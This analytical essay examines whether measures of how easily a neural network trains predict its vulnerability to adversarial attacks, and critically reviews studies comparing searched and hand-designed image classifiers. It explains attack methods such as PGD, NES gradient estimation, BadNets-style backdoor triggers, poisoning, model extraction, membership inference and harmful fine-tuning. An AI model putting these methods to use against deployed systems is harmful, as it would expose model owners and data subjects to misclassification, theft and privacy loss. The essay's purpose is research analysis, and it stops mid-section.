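# Trainability Measures as Predictors of a Neural Network's Vulnerability to Attack

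## What would it mean for ease of training to predict vulnerability?

Trainability is how quickly and reliably gradient-based training lowers a neural network's loss, especially in the early stages. Vulnerability is how easily an attacker can make the network misbehave, copy it, or learn private information about its training data. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021), a study of automatically designed networks, hypothesizes that the properties that make a network easy to train also make it easy to attack. If this is right, a few measurements, some of them available before training, could warn a developer that a network may be vulnerable.

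### How gradient descent trains a network

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class. The loss $F(w)$ is a single number that grows as those outputs depart from the right answers on the training data, and training is a search for weights $w$ that make it small. The gradient $\nabla F(w)$ lists the slope of the loss along every weight, and so points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly steps the other way:

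$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla F(w_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate.

Computing an exact gradient requires a pass over the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent, the commonly used form of gradient descent, instead uses an estimate $g$ computed from a small random batch. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) illustrates the advantage with a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. The exact gradient then takes ten times as much computation and has the same direction as before, while the batch estimate takes no more computation than it did on the smaller set.

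Networks differ a good deal in how easily they train. Chen, Gong and Wang (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours*, give the example of VGG and ResNet, two families of image classifier. VGG networks have many more weights, yet they usually perform worse and need more engineering tricks. A network's capacity to represent a good function is therefore distinct from its ability to reach that function by gradient descent. Both are distinct from generalisation, which means doing well on data outside the training set. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied very wide and very deep networks and found a regime in which trainability improves with depth while generalisation gets worse. The network ends up behaving like a hash function, memorising its training examples and learning nothing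 that carries over to new ones.

It is also unclear whether trainability is a property of a network or of how it is trained. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InTrain*, use "intrinsic trainability" to mean trainability that follows from the architecture (the layout of layers and connections) and the starting weights alone. Empirical trainability also depends on the optimiser and its settings. Only intrinsic trainability could predict vulnerability before training. But an attacker targets a network trained with a particular step size and batch size, so a security claim about architectures has to hold when those settings change.

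### Smoothness, noise and conditioning

A gradient describes the loss at one point only. How far a step can safely go depends on how quickly the gradient changes along the way, and loss smoothness captures this. The gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for all weights $w$ and $w'$,

$$\|\nabla F(w) - \nabla F(w')\| \le L\,\|w - w'\|$$

A small $L$ means a smooth loss. A gradient step of size $1/L$ lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla F(w)\|^2/2L$, so halving $L$ doubles the guaranteed progress from the same gradient. Because $L$ is a worst case over all possible weights, it is very hard to measure in a real network, and researchers use substitutes. One is sharpness, the amount by which the loss rises when the trained weights change slightly. Researchers often compute it as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the strongest curvature in any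 direction. Flatness is the opposite of sharpness. Both describe the loss near one set of weights, whereas $L$ covers all possible weights, so training can end in a flat region after passing through sharply curved ones.

Gradient variance concerns the noise in the batch estimate $g$. It is the expected squared distance between the estimate and its average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,\|g - \mathbb{E}[g]\|^2$$

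*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* illustrates the effect of noise using a single weight and many training examples. Each example has a bowl-shaped loss, and the lowest points of these bowls are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Far to the left of this range, every example's gradient moves the weight right, so sampling does no harm. Near zero, the gradients differ in sign, and a step may well go the wrong way. With a fixed step size $\eta$, the expected loss therefore falls quickly and then stalls. For a strongly convex loss (a bowl with curvature of at least $c$ everywhere), it stalls no more than $\eta L M/2c$ above the minimum, where $M$ bounds the variance that remains once the true gradient has shrunk to zero. A smaller step size lowers this bound but slows the descent.

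Both $L$ and the variance depend on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten makes $L$ ten times larger and the variance a hundred times larger, but a step size ten times smaller then gives exactly the same training run. The variance also depends on batch size, since averaging over $n$ independent examples divides it by $n$. Comparing raw values between two networks can therefore mislead unless both use the same loss scale and batch size.

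Conditioning is a ratio, so it avoids the problem with units. For example, the loss $F(a,b) = \tfrac12(100a^2 + b^2)$ has curvature 100 along $a$ and 1 along $b$. Here $L$ is 100, so the step size is 1/100. Each step multiplies the remaining error in a direction by one minus the step size times the curvature. Along $a$ that factor is zero, so one step removes the error. Along $b$ it is 0.99, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes $\ln 100 / (-\ln 0.99)$, or about 458 steps. If the curvature along $a$ is 10 instead, the step size is 1/10, the factor along $b$ is 0.9, and the same reduction takes about 44 steps. The curvature along $b$ hasn't changed, but the error there shrinks faster because the lower curvature along $a$ allows a larger step size.

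The best fixed step size for the first bowl is 2/101, which only about halves the number of steps, from 458 to about 230. At 2/100, the error along $a$ flips sign at every step without shrinking, and at larger step sizes it grows. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is 100 in the first bowl and 10 in the second.

On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent diverges once the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. In a neural network, the curvature, or sharpness, instead tends to rise during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, which researchers call the edge of stability. *Rod Flow* (2026) shows this pattern for three step sizes, and *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that a large part of training happens in this state. This makes it hard to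 treat sharpness as a property of an architecture, because its value at the end of training may reflect the step size that the developer picked.

A network has a whole spectrum of fast and slow directions, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a way of getting at it. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$ the kernel is

$$\Theta(x,x') = J(x)\,J(x')^{T}$$

where $J(x)$ holds the derivative of the network's outputs on $x$ with respect to every weight. An entry is large when a weight change that moves the output on $x$ also moves the output on $x'$. In the limit of infinite width the kernel stays constant throughout training, and under a squared-error loss the expected outputs on the training data follow a simple law. Along the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the network has learned a fraction $1 - e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$ of its target by time $t$. The largest workable step size is roughly $2/\lambda_{\max}$,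 so the slowest component closes in on its target at a rate proportional to $1/\kappa$, with $\kappa = \lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a network whose $\kappa$ diverges becomes untrainable. The convention is not universal: *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, writes the ratio so that a small value means low trainability.

$\kappa$ is attractive because it takes little compute to calculate. Chen and colleagues computed it on untrained networks, without labels, to guide neural architecture search (NAS), the automatic search for a network design that suits a task. A score computed before training to predict performance after it is called a zero-cost proxy. Across the architectures of NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of 15,625 small image classifiers, they report a Kendall correlation of −0.42 between $\kappa$ and test accuracy. Kendall's coefficient compares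 the order of every pair of items in two rankings. Ignoring ties, −0.42 means that the network with the lower $\kappa$ was also the more accurate one in about 71 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. That is useful for discarding large numbers of bad designs but rather weak for judging any single one. Zhou and colleagues add that many zero-cost proxies correlate inconsistently with accuracy across datasets and search spaces. The theory is also incomplete, because nobody has a rigorous bound on the largest workable step size for networks of finite width.

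### What the attacker can see and change

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers. A grey-box attacker knows only part of the system, for instance the architecture but not the weights.

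Evasion happens after training. The attacker leaves the model alone and changes its input slightly, so that the model misclassifies it; the altered input is an adversarial example. The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \ell(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

The gradient here is the slope of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the input, with the weights fixed. Each step changes every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss on the correct label $y$, and the projection $\Pi$ keeps the total change within a size limit $\varepsilon$. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer lowers the loss on that answer instead. Black-box attackers estimate the gradient from queries or work along the boundary between classes, and according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000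 queries. Experimenters report either the attack success rate (the share of attempts that get the output the attacker aimed for) or robust accuracy (the model's accuracy on inputs perturbed by a stated attack). Adversarial training, the best-known defence, trains the model on adversarial examples made against its current weights.

Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker controls part of the training data and may know nothing about the model. The simplest version mislabels some examples. More refined versions alter examples without changing their labels, or search for the poisoned data that makes the trained model perform worst on test data.

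A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In BadNets, a 2017 attack, the attacker stamps a small patch on some training images and relabels them as a target class. The trained network then assigns any image with the patch to that class. The attacker usually has to change both the training data and the later input, but an attacker with access to the weights can plant the backdoor by editing them directly.

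Model extraction, or functionality stealing, requires only query access. The attacker chooses inputs, records the model's outputs, and trains a copy on the pairs. Recovering the exact model is impossible in general, as NIST notes, but the attacker may only want a copy that performs about as well on the same task.

A membership inference attacker also queries the model, to learn whether a given example was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, as when the data come from a medical study of a rare disease. A simple method guesses "yes" when the model's loss on the example falls below a threshold. If the model returns only labels, the attacker can use repeated queries to estimate how far the example lies from the nearest decision boundary.

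Harmful fine-tuning is another such attack. An attacker who has a model's weights, or access to a service that adjusts them, trains the model further to restore abilities or behaviour that its developer had suppressed.

### Why easy training might mean easy attack, and why it might not

Many of these attacks are optimisation problems. PGD uses gradients as training does, but it holds the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. To extract a model, an attacker trains a copy of it. In poisoning, the victim trains on data the attacker has corrupted, and a network that fits data readily may fit corrupted data readily as well. Low gradient variance would help attackers and developers alike by letting them estimate the gradient from fewer samples, and a smooth loss would help both by keeping the estimate valid over a longer step.

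This argument has two gaps that need evidence. First, training changes the weights while evasion changes the input, and a loss can be smooth as a function of one and rough as a function of the other. Second, the optimisation that matters may be the attacker's rather than the victim's. In *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2022) computed a kernel for the attacker's trigger generator, a separate network that makes a trigger for each input. The kernel's conditioning describes how easily the attacker can train that generator, which may differ from how easily the victim trained the classifier.

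Intuition also suggests the opposite relationship. A smooth function changes little when its input changes little, so a smoother network ought to be harder to fool. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) argues along these lines that limiting the condition number of a layer's weight matrix, the most the layer can stretch an input divided by the least, lowers the bound on how far a perturbation can move the output. The overall stretch needs a limit too, since a matrix that multiplies everything by 1,000 has a condition number of 1. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis about the NTK, because the two condition numbers describe different matrices and one could be low while the other is high.

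Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "smooth", which can describe either a gentle slope or a slope that changes slowly. $L$ measures only how fast the slope changes. Consider a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, with every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01. Its slope never changes, so $L$ is zero for the score, which is as smooth as a function can be. Yet an attacker who shifts every number by 8/255, a barely visible amount, in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by about 0.96. The attacker can find this perturbation, the best one available, by computing the gradient once. If the weights were a hundred times smaller, $L$ would still be zero, but the classifier would be nearly immune to the attack. The damage a small perturbation can do thus depends heavily on the slope at the inputs that matter, and a low $L$ does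 not limit that slope.

### Correlation, prediction and cause

A trainability measure might correlate with vulnerability, predict it better than simple facts such as a network's size or accuracy, or identify one of its causes. These claims need different evidence. Research on generalisation, where people have long looked for a number that predicts test performance, offers some existing tests.

To test for correlation, an experimenter ranks a set of networks by the measure and by attack success, then compares the rankings. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) warns that a measure can reach a high Kendall coefficient without capturing why some models generalise better. It therefore computes the coefficient within small groups of models that differ in a single setting, such as batch size, and then averages over the settings. A measure that tracks only one setting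 no longer scores well.

A measure must do more than correlate with vulnerability to be a useful predictor of it. The NTK condition number $\kappa$, for example, correlates with accuracy. If the more accurate networks in some collection also happen to be easier to attack, $\kappa$ will correlate with vulnerability even if it adds nothing for someone who already knows the accuracy. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports both the rank correlation and the share of the variation in the outcome that a linear function of the measure explains. For security, the most useful figure would be the increase in that share when the measure is added to a forecast based on size and accuracy, preferably calculated on networks that weren't used to fit the forecast.

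Causation is harder still to establish, because experimenters cannot adjust $\kappa$ or $L$ directly. They change depth, width or connections, and each change alters several measures along with the network's size and accuracy. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* also applies a conditional independence test, which estimates how much information a measure carries about the outcome once the training settings are known. Such a test can rule out the recorded settings as the whole explanation, but it cannot rule out a common cause that nobody recorded. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* describes its own controlled comparison as only a small step towards causal knowledge.

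*Neural Tangent Kernel* points out that using $\kappa$ to forecast performance relies on two hypotheses, that performance correlates with trainability and that trainability correlates with $\kappa$. Using $\kappa$ to predict vulnerability would rely on a similar chain, with vulnerability in place of performance. But two linked correlations do not guarantee a correlation between the ends of the chain. If each link has a linear correlation of 0.6, the correlation between the ends can be anything from −0.28 to 1. Only a direct comparison of $\kappa$ with attack results can show whether it predicts vulnerability.

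If ease of training predicts vulnerability, developers can use it to decide which models to test more carefully, even if it doesn't cause the vulnerability. But a developer who plans to protect a model by making it harder to train is assuming that ease of training is a cause.

### A damaging input may exist and still be hard to find

The network determines whether an image has an adversarial example within a given size limit, but whether an attacker finds it also depends on the search method, the number of steps or queries, and the attacker's access. A successful PGD attack proves that a damaging perturbation exists, but PGD can also fail to find one that exists. Robust accuracy against any one attack is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against the worst perturbation.

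Defenders have often mistaken an attack's failure for robustness. Several published defences relied on masking gradients, which leaves the attacker without a useful slope to follow. NIST recounts how the Obfuscated Gradients attack got past several of them by approximating the missing gradient, and how another team circumvented 13 defences with attacks tailored to each. The adversarial examples already existed, but earlier attacks had failed to find them. This matters for the hypothesis because its mechanism (reliable gradients, long useful steps) mostly concerns how easily an attack can find adversarial examples. A network that is hard to train could look robust under PGD because the search fails, as it does with masked gradients.

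Certification tests more directly whether adversarial perturbations exist. Randomised smoothing takes the most likely prediction under random noise and proves, for some inputs, that no perturbation below a certain size can change it. Formal verification checks a network's behaviour mathematically, but the computation required limits it to certain kinds of network and makes large ones difficult to verify. If a trainability measure correlated with both certified robustness and PGD results, that would be much better evidence that the networks themselves differ.

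How easy adversarial examples are to find also depends on the attacker. In a case that NIST reports, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. A smoother loss does not speed up this kind of search, because it uses no gradient.

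## Are architectures selected for fast training easier to attack?

Many neural architecture search methods evaluate a design long before its training would finish, so they tend to pick designs that learn quickly. Pang and colleagues compared networks from such searches with networks designed by hand and found that attacks worked better on the searched ones. Trainability may not be the reason, since the two groups also differ in other ways.

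### How DARTS searches for a network

The study focuses on searches for a cell, a small module of connected nodes. The full network is a stack of these cells, typically 20. The standard example is DARTS, a 2018 method that searches by gradient descent.

In a DARTS cell, two input nodes receive the outputs of the two preceding cells, several intermediate nodes process them, and an output node joins the results. Each connection applies an operation, such as a convolution (which slides a small filter across the image), pooling (which takes local averages or maxima), or a skip connection (which passes its input on unchanged). The search selects which nodes to connect and which operation each connection applies.

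Trying every combination would take far too long, so DARTS puts all the candidate operations on every connection at once and blends their outputs:

$$\bar o(x) = \sum_{o \in O} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in O}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\, o(x)$$

Here $O$ is the set of candidates and $\alpha_o$ is a score for operation $o$. Because the blend varies smoothly with the scores, gradient descent can adjust the scores much as it adjusts ordinary weights. When the search ends, DARTS keeps the highest-scoring operation on each connection, and the developer trains the resulting network from scratch.

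Ideally the search would solve one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\alpha\; F_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w F_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$$

That is, it would choose the scores that give the lowest loss on held-out validation data once the weights are fully trained. But finding the fully trained weights $w^*(\alpha)$ would mean training a network to completion every time the scores changed, so DARTS takes a single gradient step on the weights instead.

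### Why early scoring favours fast learners

Other methods take similar shortcuts. ENAS and SNAS also adjust the weights and the architecture together, and AmoebaNet trains each candidate for only a few epochs (passes through the training data). Suppose one design reaches 80 per cent accuracy after five epochs and 96 per cent eventually, while another reaches 70 per cent after five epochs and 97 per cent eventually. A search that scores designs after five epochs will pick the first.

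Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, made this argument and looked for signs of it in cells produced by popular searches. They define a cell's depth as the number of connections on the longest path from input to output, and its width as the combined width of the intermediate nodes that connect to the inputs. The five cells they examined were close to the widest and shallowest their search spaces allowed.

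They then kept the operations of the DARTS cell and rewired its connections at random. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 small colour images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively, the original cell converged fastest and most steadily, and deeper and narrower variants converged more slowly. At ten times the default learning rate, one of the deeper variants failed to converge, while at a tenth of the default the cells differed only slightly.

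To explain the difference, Shu and colleagues use a bound for stochastic gradient descent on losses that need not be bowl-shaped. With a constant step size $\eta$ below $1/L$ and $N$ steps, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(w_R)\|^2 \le \frac{2(F(w_0) - F^*)}{N\eta} + \eta L \sigma^2$$

where $w_R$ is a randomly chosen point along the training run, $F^*$ is the lowest possible loss and $\sigma^2$ bounds the gradient variance. A smaller $L$ or $\sigma^2$ lowers the second term, and a smaller $L$ also permits larger steps, which shrink the first. A narrow, deep cell can do badly on both counts. In a chain of layers, a change to a late layer acts on a signal that every earlier layer has already stretched. For linear operations, Shu and colleagues show that the bound on $L$ for a given layer grows by the product of the largest eigenvalues of the layers before it. If each of those eigenvalues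 is 2, the bound for the fourth layer in the chain is eight times larger than in a cell where all four layers read the input directly.

The experiments show that the chosen cells learn fast, but not that the searches chose them because of early scoring. A direct test would rerun a search with every candidate trained to convergence and see whether deeper cells then win. However, the final accuracies suggest that the searches weren't choosing these cells for their eventual performance. When Shu and colleagues rewired five popular cells to be as wide and shallow as possible, test error fell for all five on CIFAR-100, but it rose for four of them on CIFAR-10 and for all five on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. All the changes were smaller than one percentage point.

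### The attacks on searched and hand-designed networks

Pang and colleagues compared architectures from ten search methods with seven hand-designed networks. The search methods were AmoebaNet, DARTS, DrNAS, ENAS, NASNet, PC-DARTS, PDARTS, SGAS, SNAS and a random sampler that draws designs from the search space without evaluating them. The hand-designed networks were BiT, DenseNet, DLA, ResNet, ResNext, VGG and WideResNet. They trained all 17 networks for 600 epochs with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet32, a 60-class subset of ImageNet with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

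Because the networks were all trained with the same recipe, differences in training recipe can't explain any difference in vulnerability, though differences in accuracy still could. On CIFAR-10 nearly all the networks scored between 96 and 97 per cent, but on ImageNet32 the searched networks averaged 74.9 per cent and the hand-designed ones 69.6.

To test evasion, Pang and colleagues ran PGD on 1,000 random test images per dataset, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. In the easy case the attacker aimed for the class to which the network assigned the second-highest probability, and in the hard case for the class with the lowest. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded against the searched networks more than 90 per cent of the time in the easy case and more than 75 per cent in the hard case. The searched networks appeared more vulnerable on all three datasets. According to the notes accompanying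 the study's code on PyPI, the expected gap on CIFAR-10 is about 10 percentage points, give or take 4.

The attacks were short, with three steps in the easy case and seven in the hard case. Each step changed a pixel by 2/255, so three steps could move it at most 6/255 from where the attack started, which is below the limit. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how quickly PGD finds adversarial examples rather than how many exist.

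The gap narrowed as the permitted change grew. Pang and colleagues varied the limit from 3/255 to 12/255 in an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer counts as a success. None of the networks had adversarial training. The attack succeeded less often against the hand-designed networks at every limit, but its success rates against both groups approached 100 per cent, so the choice between the groups made little practical difference at the larger limits.

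They also tried a black-box attack on CIFAR-10 called natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker queries the model at pairs of points on opposite sides of the current image, 400 points per step, and estimates the gradient from the differences in the answers:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{j=1}^{n/2}\big(f(x+\sigma u_j) - f(x-\sigma u_j)\big)\,u_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries, each $u_j$ is a random direction and $\sigma$ (unrelated to the gradient variance above) sets how far apart the points lie. The searched networks were again generally more vulnerable, especially in the hard case, so the gap doesn't depend on white-box access. But NES still follows an estimated gradient, so its success depends on the shape of the loss much as PGD's does.

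Pang and colleagues also argue that the searched networks share a weakness. With a limit of 4/255, attacks succeeded on seven searched networks for more than 300 of 1,000 images, but on seven hand-designed networks for fewer than 10. However, those seven were all of the hand-designed networks and only some of the searched ones, and higher success rates produce more overlap even by chance. If attacks succeeded independently on ten networks, at a rate of 70 per cent each, they would succeed on exactly seven networks for about 267 of 1,000 images. With seven networks and a rate of 50 per cent each, they would succeed on all seven for only about 8. Most of the contrast could therefore arise without any common cause.

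Pang and colleagues report a difference in the same direction for poisoning, backdoor, functionality stealing and membership inference attacks. They published the study at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022, with the same results as in their October 2021 preprint.

### How the study measured trainability

Pang and colleagues compared the smoothness of networks by plotting loss contours. For a network with trained weights $w^*$, they picked two random directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ at right angles in weight space and plotted the loss at $w^* + a d_1 + b d_2$ over a grid of values of $a$ and $b$. Widely spaced contour lines mean that the loss changes little as the weights move. In their plots, two searched networks, DARTS and ENAS, look flatter than two hand-designed ones, ResNet and DenseNet. They mention similar results for other models but give no numerical measure of smoothness.

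The plots are weak evidence about $L$ because they show only flatness around the trained weights. According to the code notes, the weight-space plots also change only the first convolutional layer, by up to 0.5 per weight along each direction. The effect of a change that size depends on how large the weights are. Many image classifiers rescale each layer's output to a standard range, so multiplying the first layer's weights by ten leaves the predictions essentially unchanged but makes the same plot look much flatter.

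They drew similar plots in input space by changing an image along two random directions, and the searched networks again looked smoother. An attacker, however, uses the most damaging direction, and a random direction is rarely close to it. In the linear classifier described earlier, the most damaging perturbation moves the score by 0.96, but choosing the sign of each change at random typically moves it by only about 0.017, so a contour plot along random directions would make this classifier look almost impossible to attack.

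Pang and colleagues also offer a theorem to connect the two spaces. If the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ in weight space, and each layer's weights are normalised, then the constant in input space is supposed to be $L/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of input values. The proof doesn't establish this, because it uses $L$ as a limit on the size of the gradient, although $L$ limits only how quickly the gradient changes. It also ends with a bound on the slope of the loss in input space rather than on how quickly that slope changes. Another error is the claim that if the squares of a row of weights sum to 1, the absolute values of the weights sum to at most $1/\sqrt n$. They always sum to at least 1. For instance, two weights of 0.71 have squares that sum to about 1 and absolute values that sum to 1.42. Even a valid bound of this kind would weaken the argument, because a gentle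 slope limits the damage that a small perturbation can do.

A weaker connection does hold when the first layer is fully connected, with weight matrix $A$ and adjustable biases. Any shift in the layer's output caused by changing the input could also be produced by changing the biases, so for a single example the Lipschitz constant in input space is at most $L\|A\|^2$, where $\|A\|$ is the most that $A$ can stretch a vector. Smoothness can thus carry over from weights to inputs, but the guarantee weakens the more the first layer can stretch its input.

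Gradient variance differed much more. Before training, it was more than a hundred times smaller in the searched networks than in the hand-designed ones. During training, it grew in the searched networks and changed little in the hand-designed ones. This fits the explanation of why the searched networks learn fast early on, but it fits the attack results less well, because PGD attacked the trained networks, whose variances had moved closer together.

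### Wide, shallow cells and skip connections

The proposed explanation is that early scoring leads to particular cell designs, which in turn make networks vulnerable. Across the nine searched cells, excluding the random sampler's, depth averages about 2.9 and width 3.3 times that of a single node. The cells vary considerably, though. ENAS has a depth of 2 and a width of 5, while DrNAS and PDARTS both have a depth of 4 and a width of 2. If width and shallowness made networks vulnerable, the attack results for DrNAS and PDARTS should differ clearly from those for ENAS, but Pang and colleagues stress how tightly the searched networks' results cluster.

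The evidence on skip connections is also mixed. A skip connection gives gradients a direct route through the network, which helps training and may help an attacker who follows the same gradients. The nine searched cells each contain one to four skip connections, and four cells have just one. Skip connections are also not unique to searched networks. They are central to ResNet's design, and they link layers throughout DenseNet.

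Skip connections might end up in searched cells even without early scoring. Pang and colleagues cite a finding that skip connections often score higher than other operations in well-optimised DARTS models. Shu and colleagues found that randomly replacing a cell's operations, while keeping its connections, barely changed how fast it converged. A search that rewarded only speed would therefore do little to favour one operation over another.

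The searched networks share other features that could explain their clustering. Their search space offers separable convolutions, which filter each channel of the image separately before mixing the channels, but not the ordinary 3×3 convolution that makes up most of VGG. Any property that separates the two groups will correlate with vulnerability across the whole collection, even if it doesn't cause the vulnerability. A more informative test would be to check within a group, for example whether the searched networks with the lowest gradient variance were also the easiest to attack. Pang and colleagues measured the variance of 16 networks but report no correlation between it and attack success, within the groups or across them.

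### What the random sampler implies

The random sampler comes closest to a control group. It draws from the same search space with the same operations but never evaluates a candidate, so it cannot favour one for learning quickly. If scoring candidates early in training makes the selected networks vulnerable, the randomly sampled network should be harder to attack than the other nine.

Pang and colleagues treat the random network as an exception to the clustering in their backdoor and membership inference results, and they infer that the vulnerability comes from specific properties of the searched designs. They note no such exception for evasion. They also leave the random network out of both the gradient-variance measurements and the comparison of cell shapes, so readers can't check whether it was less trainable, and one random design would be weak evidence either way.

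Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, drew random cells from the DARTS search space four times and attacked the trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255. The random networks had a mean robust accuracy of 14.5 per cent, with a spread of 4.7 points, compared with 7.1, 9.3 and 9.8 per cent for the networks found by DARTS, P-DARTS and PC-DARTS. This supports the idea that something about the search increases vulnerability, although the random networks were about 1.5 points less accurate on clean images and somewhat smaller.

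Five hand-designed networks averaged 23.6 per cent under the same attack. Random cells therefore closed only about two fifths of the gap between the searched and hand-designed networks. Early scoring cannot explain the rest, because nobody scored the random cells. The operations in the search space or the way the networks trained may explain it, or the space may consist mostly of designs that train easily.

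Devaguptapu and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the search space is not the source of the vulnerability. Their main evidence is that combining several small random networks, with the same total number of cells, raised robust accuracy to 21.7 per cent, close to that of hand-designed networks. But combining networks changes more than the choice of cell, and accuracy on clean images fell to 93.8 per cent.

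### Other datasets and later searches

Devaguptapu and colleagues also compared searched and hand-designed networks on four datasets, including Flowers-102, whose 102 kinds of flower are hard to tell apart. They attacked the networks with PGD and with FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and takes a single step. The ranges below are the percentages of images that networks in each group still classified correctly. On ImageNet, an image counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top five guesses.

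| Dataset | FGSM, hand-designed | FGSM, searched | PGD, hand-designed | PGD, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.1–53.5 | 51.7–66.1 | 20.0–26.2 | 3.2–11.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1–22.9 | 24.9–34.9 | 4.3–7.4 | 2.3–3.1 |
| Flowers-102 | 54.0–72.2 | 40.1–64.5 | 11.2–27.6 | 2.7–19.3 |
| ImageNet | 32.8–61.9 | 47.9–59.6 | 1.6–10.5 | 2.9–6.5 |

Under PGD, the two CIFAR datasets show the same gap that Pang and colleagues found. The gap also appears with ten steps and with AutoPGD, a stronger version run from ten random starting points, so it isn't just a product of the very short attacks Pang and colleagues used. They also used a single training recipe, whereas Devaguptapu and colleagues mostly used published models or trained networks until they matched published accuracies, so their recipes may have differed. The agreement on CIFAR is more convincing because the two studies obtained their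 networks in different ways.

The results are less consistent on the other two datasets. On Flowers-102, DARTS kept more accuracy than every hand-designed network except VGG. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 and VGG did worse under PGD than all six searched networks, and the hand-designed group's advantage came mainly from its two DenseNets. Devaguptapu and colleagues say that hand-designed networks become more robust relative to searched ones as datasets grow. This fits the FGSM results better than the PGD results. Under FGSM, the searched networks lose the clear lead they held on CIFAR-100, but under PGD the gap between the two groups is widest on the smaller datasets.

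EfficientNet is another exception, so automatic search doesn't always produce a fragile network. It systematically scales up a base network found by automatic search. One of the larger versions, B4, kept 17.0 per cent accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, compared with 10.5 per cent for the best hand-designed network.

The FGSM results also fit poorly with the proposed mechanism. If the loss in input space had a nearly constant slope within the attack limit, a single gradient would point to nearly the best perturbation, and PGD's extra steps would gain little. FGSM should then work well against searched networks. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy was 52 per cent under FGSM and 24 per cent under PGD. The drop was larger for DARTS, from 59 to 7 per cent, and for NSGA-Net, another searched network, from 66 to 11. A steep slope would explain why PGD works so well against these networks, but not why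 FGSM works relatively badly. This suggests that their gradients change direction more within the attack limit, the opposite of what the input-space contours seemed to show.

*Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) reports a DARTS-based network that withstood attacks better than several ResNets. Under the Square attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients, it kept 58.5 per cent accuracy, against 55.3 for the best ResNet. But the network also learned with a mixture of biologically inspired training rules, so the result can't be credited to its architecture alone.

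Adversarial training causes a similar difficulty. *NERO-Net* (2026), which presents a search for robust image classifiers, notes that studies in this area often rely on it, making the architecture's own contribution hard to isolate. Adversarial training can also change how networks compare. After Pang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks adversarially, DARTS was about as accurate and robust as the hand-designed networks, while DrNAS was less accurate and less robust.

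*HERCULES* (2026), a paper on architecture search, describes AdvRush, a method that looks for robust designs by penalising large Hessian eigenvalues to make the loss smoother in input space. Pang and colleagues, by contrast, treat that smoothness as a help to the attacker.

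## Does a smoother loss make adversarial examples weaker or easier to find?

In an evasion attack, the attacker searches for a small change to an input that raises the loss on the right answer. Pang and colleagues argue that smoothness helps with this search, because the gradient of a smooth loss remains a good guide as the input moves. They use this to explain PGD's success against the searched networks, and they extend the argument to black-box attacks, which should need fewer queries to estimate a gradient reliably. But smoothness also limits how sharply the loss can bend upwards, so the changes available to the attacker may do less damage. A smoother loss can therefore make adversarial examples both easier to find and weaker.

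### Slope and curvature

Along any one direction, the loss near an input is roughly

$$\ell(d) \approx \ell_0 + g\,d + \tfrac12 c\,d^2$$

where $d$ is the distance moved, $\ell_0$ is the loss at the starting point, $g$ is the slope there and $c$ is the curvature. If the loss must rise by $m$ before the network changes its answer, the attacker has to move a distance of

$$d = \frac{g}{c}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2cm}{g^2}} - 1\right)$$

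or simply $m/g$ when the curvature is zero. The table gives both quantities for a few values.

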